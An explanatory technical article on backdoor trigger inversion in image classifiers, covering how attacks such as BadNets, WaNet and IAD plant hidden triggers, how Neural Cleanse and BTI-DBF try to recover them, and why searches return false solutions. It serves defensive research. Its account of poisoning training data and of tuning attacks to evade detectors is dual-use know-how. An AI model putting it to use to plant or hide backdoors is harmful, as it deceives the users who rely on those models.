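# Separating Benign from Backdoor Features in Trigger Inversion

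## What is trigger inversion, and what must it get right?

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker trains into a model. A backdoored image classifier labels ordinary images correctly, but when an image has a certain pattern or alteration, called the trigger, it predicts the label the attacker chose. Trigger inversion means trying to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, without any image that contains it. A defender who succeeds can tell that the model has a backdoor, and can then use the reconstructed trigger to repair the model or screen input images.

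Trigger inversion is difficult mainly because many changes to an image will alter a classifier's prediction, and most of them are unrelated to the backdoor. *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposes BTI-DBF, a method that first isolates the features a model uses on clean images and then searches for the trigger outside them. Judging whether this works requires some knowledge of the attacks and of what a defender has access to.

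### How attackers plant a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack that most later ones build on. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. Whoever does the training can poison the data. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images, changes their labels to a chosen target class, and trains the network on these together with untouched images. Nothing else about the training has to change. The network learns the normal task from the clean images and the link between trigger and target class from the poisoned ones.

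In one demonstration, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on a traffic sign. The backdoored network misclassified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. A user who tests such a model on held-out clean images won't find the backdoor, because none of those images contains the trigger.

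An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned images to a training set of roughly 600,000 faces, without knowing the network or the rest of the data. The trigger then worked more than 90% of the time.

In an all-to-one attack, the trigger makes the model assign every image to the same target class. In an all-to-all attack, the target depends on the image's true class. Usually it is the next class, so images from class 1 are classified as class 2, and images from the last class are classified as class 1.

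### Six attacks that recur

Three of the standard attacks, including BadNets and Blended, use the same pattern on every image. BadNets stamps a small patch on the image. The patch is only 2 by 2 pixels in Xu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a common test set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The Blended attack, from Chen and colleagues, faintly mixes a fixed picture into the whole image, for instance at one part picture to nine parts original.

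*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) introduces the label-consistent attack (LC), which poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so every label looks right to a human checker. Adding the patch alone fails, since the network can learn those images from their normal content and ignore the patch. Turner and colleagues therefore first distort the images slightly to make them hard to classify, so the network relies on the patch.

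With the other three attacks, the change to the pixels varies from image to image. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends each image slightly, always according to the same warping field. *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) rounds the colors to fewer levels and then dithers, spreading the rounding errors over neighboring pixels to hide them. Both attacks apply a fixed rule whose effect depends on the image.

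*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) introduced the input-aware attack, IAD, which has no trigger pattern shared across images. A second network generates a separate trigger for each image. The training data include images that carry another image's trigger but keep their own correct label, so the classifier learns to ignore mismatched triggers. On CIFAR-10, it correctly labeled 88% of images that carried a trigger made for a different image.

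### The defender's position

The defender has a model from a third party and must decide whether it is safe to use. They have the complete model, including its weights, so they can run it, compute gradients through it and retrain it. Someone who can only query a model through an online service cannot do most of what follows. The defender also has a small set of correctly labeled clean images. In the main experiments of Xu and colleagues, this is 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The defender has no poisoned images and does not know the trigger, the target class or whether the model has a backdoor.

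A user may have to keep the model even though discarding it would be safer. Wang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) that the user may have no other supplier and cannot train a replacement without the original training data.

### Neural Cleanse step by step

Neural Cleanse was the first trigger inversion method, and most of its successors borrow from it. It is based on the idea that a backdoor works as a shortcut. A trigger has to work on almost any image and be small enough to escape notice. In a backdoored model, pushing every image into the target class therefore takes a much smaller change than pushing every image into another class.

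The search starts from a general recipe for putting a trigger on an image x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

Here t is a pattern of colors the size of the image, and m is a mask with one value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. The defender picks a candidate class c and looks for the mask and pattern that minimize, over the clean images,

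L(f(x′), c) + λ · |m|

The term L(f(x′), c) is the classification loss, which is low when the model f assigns the altered image to class c. The term |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which adds a penalty for every pixel the trigger changes. The weight λ sets the balance between the two, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that f assigns more than 99% of the clean images to class c once they are altered. Gradient descent updates only m and t, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

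The defender doesn't know the target class, so they repeat the search for every class. This is slow when there are many classes, and a full scan of a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours.

The last step checks whether any class needs a suspiciously small mask. Suppose a ten-class model yields masks of size 12, 60, 65, 70, 72, 75, 78, 80, 85 and 90. The median is 73.5, and the median distance from it is 7.5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, gives 11.1. The mask of size 12 is 61.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 61.5 / 11.1, or about 5.5. The next smallest mask has an index of 1.2. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose mask is smaller than the median and has an index above 2, and takes that class's mask and pattern as the recovered trigger.

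The index was above 3 in the first six backdoored models that Wang and colleagues tested and below 2 in the matching clean models. The test still falsely flagged some individual classes, including 23 in the 1,283-class model.

All of this depends on the trigger being small, shared by all images and aimed at only a few classes. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the index fell below the threshold once the trigger grew past 14 by 14 pixels in a 32-by-32 image. It also became unreliable when more than eight classes had their own backdoors. An all-to-all attack is even harder to detect because every class is a target, so none should stand out.

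Nguyen and Tran found that models backdoored with IAD passed the Neural Cleanse test, which they attribute to the lack of a single small pattern that activates the backdoor on all images. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023) argue in *UNICORN* that the inversion method itself is at fault, because it can describe a pattern laid over pixels but not a warp or a change in color depth.

The trigger a network learns can differ from the one the attacker applied, and inversion has only the learned one to work from. This happened with WaNet, Nguyen and Tran's warping backdoor. When they first trained it in the standard way, Neural Cleanse detected it. The networks had learned pixel-level artifacts of the warping instead of the warp itself. To evade detection, Nguyen and Tran had to add training images with other, random warps and correct labels.

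### Features, extractor and head

Later methods look for the backdoor partly in the model's internal activations, so they split the classifier in two. The feature extractor, made up of the convolutional layers, turns an image into a long list of numbers called features. The head, made up of the final layers, turns those features into a score for each class. Xu and colleagues split the classifier after the last convolutional layer, as UNICORN does by default, while *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) splits it just before the final classification layer. The two splits are nearly the same in ResNet-18, the network used in most of these experiments, because a single fully connected layer follows the convolutions.

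Benign features are the activations that the model uses to classify clean images correctly, and backdoor features are the activations through which the trigger changes the prediction. BTI-DBF relies on telling them apart, and early evidence suggested that this is sometimes possible. In the last convolutional layer of one traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. The trigger did not affect the other neurons in that layer.

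The boundary between benign and backdoor neurons is not entirely clean. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how strongly they reacted to the trigger, and found that the top 1% were enough to keep a backdoor working. But they had to remove close to 30% to disable the backdoor in their GTSRB model. A backdoor may therefore involve more neurons than it needs to work.

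### How researchers score attacks and inversions

Benign accuracy (BA) is the share of clean test images that a model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's label. A successful attack leaves both high, and a successful repair brings ASR close to zero without lowering BA much.

Turner and colleagues measure ASR only on images from outside the target class. Otherwise, target-class images that the model classifies correctly would count as successes, and a clean ten-class model would score about 10%. In all-to-all attacks, ASR is also limited by BA, because the network has to recognize the true class before it can shift the label. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, BppAttack reached an ASR of 99.99% in its all-to-one form but only 78.72% in its all-to-all form, which is about as high as it could get with a BA of 78.84%.

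The target identification rate is the share of trials in which the inversion identifies the true target class. Xu and colleagues call this the detection success rate. They trained ten models with different target classes and ran every method five times on each. They then fed the recovered triggered images to the model and took the most frequent prediction as the method's answer. With ten classes, guessing would be right 10% of the time.

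Feature distance (FD) measures how far images with the recovered trigger are from images with the attacker's real trigger in the model's feature space. It compares features instead of pixels because a backdoor often responds to a range of patterns, so a recovered trigger can look different from the real one and still activate the backdoor. Computing FD requires the real trigger, so researchers can measure it in experiments but defenders can't.

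A small distance (FD) also does not guarantee that the search found the backdoor, and distances are not comparable across attacks. For Neural Cleanse, Xu and colleagues report an FD of 8.20 on BadNets, where it identified the right class in every trial, and 0.09 on IAD, where it did so in 18% of trials.

### What each use demands

A defender can use a recovered trigger to detect a backdoored model, repair it, or clean its inputs. How accurate the trigger must be depends on the use.

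Detection is the least demanding use of trigger inversion, since the search only has to give different results on backdoored and clean models, and preferably identify the right class. Wang and colleagues tested two face-recognition models with backdoors from the Trojan Attack, a method that designs the trigger to excite chosen neurons. In one model, the attacker's trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the recovered mask had a size of 311 and sat in a different part of the image. The outlier test still correctly flagged the model. Detection fails, however, if the search finds an equally small mask in a clean model.

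The match matters more for repair, though how much more depends on the technique. One technique is pruning, which switches off the neurons that react most to the recovered trigger. When Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in that same model, the ASR of the recovered trigger fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender can test only the recovered trigger, so the repair would appear to have nearly succeeded.

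The other option is unlearning, fine-tuning the model on images that carry the recovered trigger and their correct labels. This brought the original trigger's ASR down to 3.7%, but fine-tuning the same model on clean images alone brought it down to 10.9%, so the recovered trigger accounts for only part of the drop. The four models with BadNets backdoors are a fairer test, because fine-tuning them on clean images alone left the ASR above 93%. Adding the recovered trigger took it below 7%. However, the recovered trigger also looked most like the original in these models, so they are weaker evidence that unlearning tolerates an inaccurate trigger.

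A defense that cleans inputs must handle the attacker's real trigger each time it arrives. The simpler version is a filter that rejects any image whose activations resemble those the recovered trigger produces. When Wang and colleagues set their filter to reject 5% of clean images, it missed fewer than 2% of triggered images on the BadNets models. It missed 4.3% and 28.5% on the two Trojan Attack models, where the recovered and original triggers produced less similar neuron activations.

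The more ambitious version, which Xu and colleagues build on top of BTI-DBF, trains a network to remove the trigger from an image while keeping the image usable for the classifier. This probably places the highest demands on the recovered trigger. The purifying network is trained only on recovered triggers, so it may fail to remove an original trigger that differs too much from them. It also processes every image, so any damage it does to clean images lowers benign accuracy.

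## Why does the search return class features or adversarial perturbations instead of the trigger?

Any small change that moves most images into the target class scores well on the Neural Cleanse objective, which has no term specific to backdoors. The attacker's trigger is one such change, but there are usually others, and the search will return one of those instead if it scores better.

### A worked example

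Suppose only two features matter for a backdoored model's target class. The target margin is the score of the target class minus the highest score of any other class, so the model predicts the target class once the margin rises above zero. For a typical clean image,

margin = −4 + 1c + 5t

Here c is the amount of a class feature that the search adds (for example, wings if the target class is airplane), and t is the amount of the trigger feature. Each unit of c adds 0.2 to the size penalty, and each unit of t adds 1.5.

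Using c alone, the search needs 4 units to bring the margin to zero, for a penalty of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Using t alone, it needs 0.8 units, for a penalty of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Any mixture has a penalty between these two, so the search returns only the class feature.

The search returns c instead of the trigger t, even though t is five times as strong per unit, because c gains more margin per unit of penalty. The ratio is 1 / 0.2 = 5 for c and 5 / 1.5 ≈ 3.3 for t. The search would return t if its penalty were less than 1.0 per unit. This fits the weaker results of Neural Cleanse on larger triggers, which add more to the penalty.

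If a constraint holds c at zero, only the trigger can close the gap, and the search returns it with a penalty of 1.2. Xu and colleagues build BTI-DBF on this idea. The constraint is enough here because the example has only two features. In a real network, forbidding class features still leaves open any other low-penalty route to the target class.

The same example shows why trigger size alone may not reveal a backdoor. In a clean model, the margin is −4 + 1c, and the lowest penalty for a solution is again 0.8. The search returns the same pattern with the same penalty from both models, so a test that looks for unusually small triggers cannot tell them apart.

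### Features of the target class

In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and planted a BadNets backdoor aimed at class 1. They then ran inversion for each class. They dropped the penalty on mask size so that the search would find the most powerful features it could, but kept a term that rewards similarity to the original image. The search tended to produce features of the class itself for the nine clean classes, but it produced the trigger for class 1.

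A clean class has no trigger, so the search most naturally uses the class's own features. In a backdoored class it can use either, and on simple digits the trigger was the stronger of the two. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues warn that this may not hold on GTSRB (traffic signs) or larger datasets, where strong class features can yield perturbations about as small as a trigger. Their analysis covers one model, and they judged the reconstructions by eye. It illustrates the two possible results but doesn't measure how often the search returns the wrong one.

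Faces seem to be a harder case. *Isolate Trigger* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on keeping such features out of the search, gives an example in which Neural Cleanse reconstructed a face instead of the trigger. The paper attributes this to the network spending many more training rounds on facial features than on the trigger, which makes the search respond to the facial features first. When an image contains both, however, the trigger decides the prediction. In the terms of the worked example, the trigger has the larger weight but the face is easier to reach. The paper gives only this one example and does not report how often this happens.

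A class feature can also be very small. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for filtering out such results and describes a clean ImageNet model that classified 78% of hummingbird images as juncos when they contained a 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak. In another clean model, two classes of synthetic road sign were blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol at the center. The search recovered a pattern resembling the target class's symbol, and two scanners reported the model as backdoored.

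Liu and colleagues point out that the search can often cause the same misclassification by suppressing strong features of the image's original class, without adding anything from the target class. A defender who only checks whether the recovered pattern looks like the target class would miss this.

### Universal adversarial perturbations

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single small change that makes a model misclassify most images it is added to, whether or not the model has a backdoor. It is usually faint and spread over the whole image. The original form only has to cause errors, but an attacker can also design one that makes the model predict a chosen class.

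Xu, Ersoy and colleagues construct the targeted kind with a procedure that doesn't require a backdoor. They go through a few hundred clean images in turn. If an image with the current perturbation is not yet classified as the target class, they compute the smallest extra change that would make it so and add that change to the perturbation, keeping the total within a size limit. They repeat this until the perturbation works on a set share of the images.

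The size penalty in Neural Cleanse does little to rule out such solutions, because it adds up the mask's values. Changing 1,000 pixels with a mask value of 0.05 adds the same penalty as replacing 50 pixels completely. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse ten times on a clean CIFAR-10 model, looking for a pattern that makes the model classify planes as dogs. Many of the mask values fell between 0 and 0.1, which leaves at least 90% of the original pixel in place. One such pattern touched 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of test images. The faint changes contributed to this success rate, which dropped quickly once they had removed all but the 150 largest changes.

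The optimizer is part of the cause. Neural Cleanse adjusts the mask and the pattern together, and because it multiplies the two, the search can get stuck in a solution that is far from the smallest. Tao, Shen and colleagues replaced the product with a direct penalty on each pixel's change and found a plane-to-dog pattern of 39 pixels that worked 83% of the time.

The better optimizer also helped with real backdoors. On four models with WaNet, the warping attack, Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, all below the detection threshold of 2. The new method gave 2.25 to 3.15, so it detected all four. Tao, Shen and colleagues think the models had learned low-level features such as curly lines, which a small pattern can reproduce. Apparently a small pattern could activate the backdoor in these models, but Neural Cleanse had failed to find it.

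A stronger search also finds better false triggers. In a clean ImageNet model, the new method changed only 822 pixels to get 70% of loggerhead turtle images classified as kangaroos. Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 pixels and reached 28%, while a targeted UAP, limited to a very faint change, reached 2%. A better optimizer gets closer to the minimum of the objective, but that minimum may have nothing to do with a backdoor.

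A UAP can still help detect a backdoor. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues argue that in a backdoored model it tends to exploit the shortcut the backdoor created, and they start their search from it. In 15 models with the input-aware attack (IAD), their method identified the right target every time, whereas Neural Cleanse and its successor TABOR classified all 15 as clean. This is good evidence that an adversarial perturbation can contain information about the backdoor.

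Adversarial attacks do not necessarily lead to the backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports a test with projected gradient descent, a standard attack that alters an image step by step within a size limit. When the attack had no target class, it caused many errors in backdoored models but did not favor the attacker's target class. When aimed at that class, the attack may use the backdoor or an unrelated weakness, and reaching the class does not reveal which. The result does not refute Universal Soldier, because these standard attacks do not search for one shared pattern. But it does mean that a high success rate is poor evidence that a search has found the trigger.

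The difference between a trigger and an adversarial perturbation matters for repair. *InverTune* (2025), which defends models trained on images and text together, compares fine-tuning on adversarial perturbations with fine-tuning after inverting the trigger. Inverting the trigger first removed more of the backdoor and preserved more of the model's accuracy.

### Natural backdoors

A natural backdoor is a pattern that acts like a trigger although nobody planted it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, give a definition that covers planted and natural backdoors alike. An accurate model f has a backdoor vulnerability if some transformation g satisfies two conditions:

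E[L(f(g(x)), y_t)] ≤ τ

Φ(h(g(x)), h(x)) ≤ β

The first condition requires the average loss toward the target class y_t to be small, so g must move most images to that class. The second limits how much g may change an image. The function h maps the image to the space where the change is measured, such as pixels or features, and Φ is the distance in that space. A small distance is used as a proxy for whether a person would still recognize the original class.

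These conditions closely match the two terms that trigger inversion minimizes. A planted backdoor differs from a natural one in how it got into the model, but the defender has no record of the training. Searching for the smallest effective change cannot recover that information, so any method that separates planted from natural backdoors needs an additional assumption about what planted triggers look like inside the network.

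Natural backdoors are also common. Tao, Wang and colleagues examined 56 normally trained models from public sources, 40 of them image classifiers, and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the image made one ImageNet classifier assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. A planted patch they show for comparison covered 4.6%.

Tao, Wang and colleagues counted a natural backdoor as valid only if it was no larger than the corresponding planted one. On 20 CIFAR-10 models, the best natural patches worked on 88% of test images on average, and on at least 75% in every model. Not every kind of trigger has a natural counterpart. For example, natural WaNet-style warps worked only 31.5% of the time, which they attribute to the very specific distortions involved.

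The main cause seems to be the training data. In one test, natural triggers built to work on three CIFAR-10 models at once were applied to other models with different architectures. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing, although one type dropped to around half on three of those models. Models that share only their training data thus tend to share these weaknesses. Tao, Wang and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to the same low-level features of the dataset. Tao, Shen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a face dataset in which one person always wears a distinctive pair of glasses, which may then become a trigger for that person's label.

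The three kinds of false solution overlap. A junco's beak is a class feature, but it also works as a trigger, which makes it a natural backdoor. A UAP, like a natural backdoor, is a single change that works on many images, but it normally has to be imperceptible and doesn't have to target a particular class. A natural backdoor's trigger can be a visible patch or a change in color style.

Researchers also disagree about whether a natural backdoor is a false result. Tao, Wang and colleagues consider it as dangerous as a planted one, since an attacker can exploit both. Liu and colleagues in effect argue that the user needs to know which kind it is. A planted backdoor is evidence of an attack and a reason to reject the model, while a natural one may only reflect the similarity of two classes.

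Natural backdoors also appear harder to remove. Liu and colleagues applied unlearning to five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models and measured how large a trigger had to be before and after. The average size rose from 19 to 97 for planted triggers but only from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural ones. Unlearning the natural triggers also reduced accuracy more. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that a defender who mistakes a natural trigger for the planted one may lose more accuracy and get a less effective repair.

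### Flagging a clean model

False solutions can cause a scanner to report a backdoor in a clean model, or to detect a real backdoor but identify the wrong target class.

The largest counts of the first error come from Liu and colleagues, who used models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. They mainly used the scanner ABS, which looks for neurons that can push many images into one class and then inverts a trigger from them. It searches separately for patches and for image filters like Instagram's. They also tested Neural Cleanse and two scanners based on work by the research institute SRI. SRI-RE applies a simple cutoff to the recovered triggers, while SRI-CLS uses a classifier trained on 800 models known to be clean or backdoored.

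| Scanner | Models | Clean models flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS, patches | TrojAI round 2 | 218 of 552 | 39% |
| ABS, filters | TrojAI round 2 | 293 of 552 | 53% |
| ABS, patches | TrojAI round 3 | 208 of 504 | 41% |
| ABS, filters | TrojAI round 3 | 334 of 504 | 66% |
| ABS, patches | TrojAI round 4 | 355 of 504 | 70% |
| ABS, filters | TrojAI round 4 | 376 of 504 | 75% |
| ABS, patches | ImageNet | 7 of 17 | 41% |
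| Neural Cleanse | TrojAI round 2 | 332 of 552 | 60% |
| SRI-RE | TrojAI round 2 | 272 of 552 | 49% |
| SRI-CLS | TrojAI round 2 | 17 of 158 | 11% |

The ABS figures are close to a worst case. Liu and colleagues let ABS return large triggers so that it would miss few real backdoors and give their filter many false ones to remove. At that setting, ABS found 254 of the 276 patch backdoors in round 2. Neural Cleanse did worse on both detection and false positives, finding 180 of 252 backdoored models and flagging 60% of the clean ones.

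Much of the problem comes from the limit on trigger size. Planted patches in round 2 ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels. To find the largest, a scanner must accept recovered triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, but at that limit ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

The number of clean images also matters. Competitors received 2 to 5 in round 4, down from 10 to 20 in the earlier rounds. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise in false positives to this drop, because a meaningless pattern can easily work on every image when there are so few.

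A later analysis of the competition, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), suggests a milder problem. It covers each team's best entry in the first twelve rounds, some of which used text models. Depending on the round, at least half the teams misjudged between 1% and 14% of the clean models. These entries were tuned for overall accuracy and did not all rely on inversion, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for ABS.

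It is also unclear whether natural backdoors caused those errors. The organizers had introduced adversarial training (training a model on images altered to fool it) partly to suppress natural triggers. But Reese and colleagues found that the misjudged clean models tended to have received more of this training than other clean models. They did not establish why, and the pattern did not hold in every round.

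Reese and colleagues also searched directly for natural triggers in round 11, using patches placed and processed like the planted ones. After they excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger's source or target class, success rates were similar in clean and backdoored models. The natural patches were less reliable than planted triggers, which worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses can divert a search but did not distort the competition's results.

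This seems to conflict with the 93.82% success rate of the small ImageNet patch, but the two searches had different constraints. The round 11 models had adversarial training, and the patches had to work despite effects such as rain and fog. Reliability may help distinguish planted from natural triggers under those conditions, but not in general.

### Naming the wrong target

The second error occurs when another class is easier to reach than the attacker's target. In the worked example, reaching the target class through its class feature has a cost of 0.8. If another class starts with a margin of −3 and has a class feature of the same strength and cost, the cost of reaching it is only 0.6. A scanner that picks the class with the lowest cost will then name the wrong class, even though the model does have a backdoor. If all classes have about the same cost, none stands out and the scanner will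 miss the backdoor.

With small patches, scanners rarely identify only wrong target classes. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues recorded whether each scanner identified the true target alone, the true target along with other classes, or only wrong classes. Together, their tables cover 320 models with patch backdoors of various sizes on four datasets. Neural Cleanse flagged 305 of them. It identified the true target alone in 294 and along with other classes in 11, and it never identified only wrong classes. It classified the remaining 15 as clean. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues believe that it missed some of the CIFAR-10 backdoors because it had captured class features.

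The same experiments show that a method can make one of the two errors without the other. On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse flagged 3 of 15 clean models, but the classes it flagged included the true target in all 30 backdoored models. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues suggest that strong class features may explain the false alarms, but they also point to GTSRB's larger number of classes. The more classes a scanner tests, the greater the chance that one will look unusual.

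Small patches are the easiest case, however, because they incur little size penalty. In the BTI-DBF experiments, Neural Cleanse usually failed to identify the right class on IAD. Even a search designed around the planted trigger's shape can return something other than the trigger. In round 11, Reese and colleagues examined small patches that made backdoored models misclassify images more than 80% of the time. Where the original class had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches led to the attacker's label, and the rest led to other classes.

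A recent example comes from *GARD* (2026), which tested InverTune on a model trained on images and text. InverTune optimizes a small adversarial patch and takes the class that the model predicts most often on patched images as the backdoor's target. The test used a backdoor with the target class "banana" and replaced its local trigger with one spread over the whole image. The backdoor worked on 93.77% of triggered images, but InverTune identified the target as "screen", which the model predicted for 72.95% of patched images.

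A stricter detection threshold would not correct this kind of error, because it leaves the order of the classes unchanged. It can reduce the number of clean models that a scanner flags, but the scanner will also miss more backdoors. To identify the right target, the search has to penalize or exclude the class features and adversarial perturbations that compete with the trigger.

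## How does BTI-DBF isolate benign features and then search outside them?

A defender has to identify the features that compete with the trigger before excluding them. Clean images contain no trigger, so they show which features the model uses for its normal task. BTI-DBF fits these benign features first and treats the rest as suspect.

BTI-DBF reverses the usual order. According to Xu and colleagues, earlier methods begin by approximating the backdoor features, which means guessing both the target class and the form of the trigger. Even UNICORN and the related method FeatureRE, which work with features, have to assume a form. If the real trigger takes a different form, the approximation can be poor.

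One of the paper's reviewers objected that the scanner ABS had already separated backdoor features from benign ones before inverting a trigger. In *Author Response (Reviewer pvdL)*, Xu and colleagues reply that they never claimed to be the first to separate the two. They consider fitting the benign features first to be new, since ABS also starts with the backdoor features.

### Step 1: the feature mask

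BTI-DBF splits the classifier into a feature extractor and a head, and gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1. A weight near 1 marks the feature as benign. These weights form the feature mask m, which is the same for every image. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the mask has 8,192 weights because the extractor outputs 512 channels of 4 by 4 values.

Let z be the features of a clean image and y its correct label. BTI-DBF looks for the mask that minimizes, summed over the clean images,

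L(head(z · m), y) − L(head(z · (1 − m)), y)

The mask multiplies each feature by its own weight. The first term is the classification loss when the head receives only the features the mask keeps, so it is low when those features are enough to classify the image correctly.

The second term is the loss when the head receives only the features the mask leaves out. The objective subtracts this loss, so it improves as the loss rises, and the left-out features should lead to wrong predictions. If those features contain no information, a ten-class model that gives every class the same score has a loss of about 2.3. Features that point to a wrong class produce a higher loss, so the second term favors leaving out features that count against the correct label.

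Gradient descent changes only the mask, while the model's weights stay fixed. The defender doesn't have to choose what share of the features to call benign, which Xu and colleagues count as an advantage. But the objective has no term to keep the mask small, and Xu, Liu and colleagues, who developed BAN, argue that the mask can end up almost entirely ones.

### A two-channel example

A toy model, which is not from the paper, illustrates what can and cannot be learned from clean images. It has two classes, horse and airplane, and the attacker's target is airplane. The horse score is the value of channel z₁, and the airplane score is the value of channel z₂, which responds only to the trigger. A clean horse image has the features (z₁, z₂) = (2, 0), so the backdoor channel z₂ is inactive.

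With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. The objective then depends on m₁, the weight of the horse channel, as follows:

| m₁ | Loss on kept features | Loss on leftover features | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.566 |
| 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.693 | −0.566 |

The objective keeps falling, from 0.566 to −0.566, so gradient descent raises m₁ until it reaches 1. The mask correctly marks the horse channel as benign.

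However, m₂ stays at its starting value, because the gradient for a mask weight is proportional to the feature it multiplies, and z₂ is zero. In the published algorithm every weight starts at 0, so the final mask is (1, 0), which marks the backdoor channel as suspect. If the weights had started at 1, the final mask would have been (1, 1), and BTI-DBF would have treated the backdoor channel as benign given the same clean image.

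In a real network, a backdoor channel may be slightly active on clean images. Suppose z₂ is 0.1 on the horse image. This adds a little to the score of the wrong class, so the gradient pushes m₂ down, one-twentieth as strongly as it pushes m₁ up. Clean images of airplanes, the target class, would push m₂ up because the same activation supports their correct label, but they make up only a tenth of the clean images in a model with ten equally common classes.

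So far the toy model can't recognize a real airplane. To fix this, we can add a third channel, z₃, that responds to wings, and make the airplane score z₂ + z₃. A clean airplane image has features (0, 0, 2). It pushes m₃ up to 1, just as the horse image pushed up m₁, and the mask becomes (1, 0, 1).

If the defender had no clean airplanes, m₃ would stay at 0 and wings would count as a suspect feature. The next step could then return wings as the trigger, the kind of false solution BTI-DBF is meant to rule out. The defender doesn't know the target class, so the clean images need to cover every class.

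### Step 2: the backdoor generator

With the mask fixed, BTI-DBF trains a backdoor generator G, a network that takes a clean image x and returns a presumed triggered version G(x). Let z′ be the features of G(x). Training minimizes, summed over the clean images,

‖(z − z′) · m‖ − ‖(z − z′) · (1 − m)‖

subject to ‖x − G(x)‖ ≤ τ

The double bars denote the size of a change, normally its L2 norm (the square root of the summed squares). The first term penalizes changes to benign features, and the second rewards changes to the remaining ones. τ limits how far the generator may alter the image.

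Applied to the clean horse image with the mask (1, 0, 1), the objective gives these values:

| Change to the horse image | New features | Objective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the trigger | (2, 3, 0) | −3 | Airplane |
| Remove the horse feature | (0, 0, 0) | +2 | Tie |
| Add wings | (2, 0, 3) | +3 | Airplane |

The trigger and the wings both change the prediction to "airplane", but step 2 rewards the trigger and penalizes the wings. It also penalizes removing the horse feature, the other shortcut Liu and colleagues described in their work on false triggers.

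But step 2 identifies the backdoor channel only by exclusion. Neither step uses an image that contains the trigger, so z₂ is singled out only because it isn't used for clean images. Suppose a fourth channel is also inactive on clean images but is unrelated to the backdoor, and faint noise within the limit τ can raise it by 5. That noise would give an objective of −5, so step 2 would select it over the trigger. This would happen even if the fourth channel had no effect on the prediction, because the objective doesn't include the class scores.

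The limit τ is essential because the reward for changing suspect features has no upper bound, so the generator could otherwise keep improving the objective by distorting the image further. In the published algorithm, each update first checks the size of the change. If the change is within τ, the update improves the objective above. If it is larger, the update only brings G(x) closer to x. Neural Cleanse minimizes the size of the change, whereas BTI-DBF sets a limit in advance and searches within it for the largest effect on suspect features.

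The generator can also alter each image differently, whereas Neural Cleanse finds one mask and one pattern for all images. In principle, it can therefore imitate a warp such as WaNet's or the image-specific triggers of the input-aware attack (IAD). To see the trigger for a particular image, the defender subtracts the original image from the generator's output, G(x) − x.

Mask weights can lie between 0 and 1. If the generator changes a single feature with weight m by an amount d, the objective is (2m − 1) · d. A feature with a weight of 0.7 therefore carries a net penalty of 0.4 per unit of change, and one with a weight of 0.3 carries a net reward of 0.4. The objective penalizes changes to features with weights above 0.5 and rewards changes to those with weights below it. Both effects weaken as the weight approaches 0.5, where the two terms cancel.

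### Finding the target class without a loop

Neural Cleanse needs a candidate class because its loss measures how closely the model's predictions on altered images match that class. Neither step of BTI-DBF has such a term. The mask objective uses only the correct labels of clean images, which the defender already has, and the generator objective uses no labels.

One mask and one generator are therefore enough for any number of classes. The model's most frequent prediction on the generated images gives the target class. The generator can also send images from different classes to different targets, as an all-to-all backdoor requires, but the most frequent prediction is then not a useful summary.

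Xu and colleagues report that BTI-DBF took about 60 seconds on CIFAR-10, more than 20 times faster than UNICORN and more than 3 times faster than the quickest alternative, the pixel-based optimizer of Tao, Shen and colleagues. They say the advantage grows with the number of classes, which is expected because the other methods repeat their search for each class.

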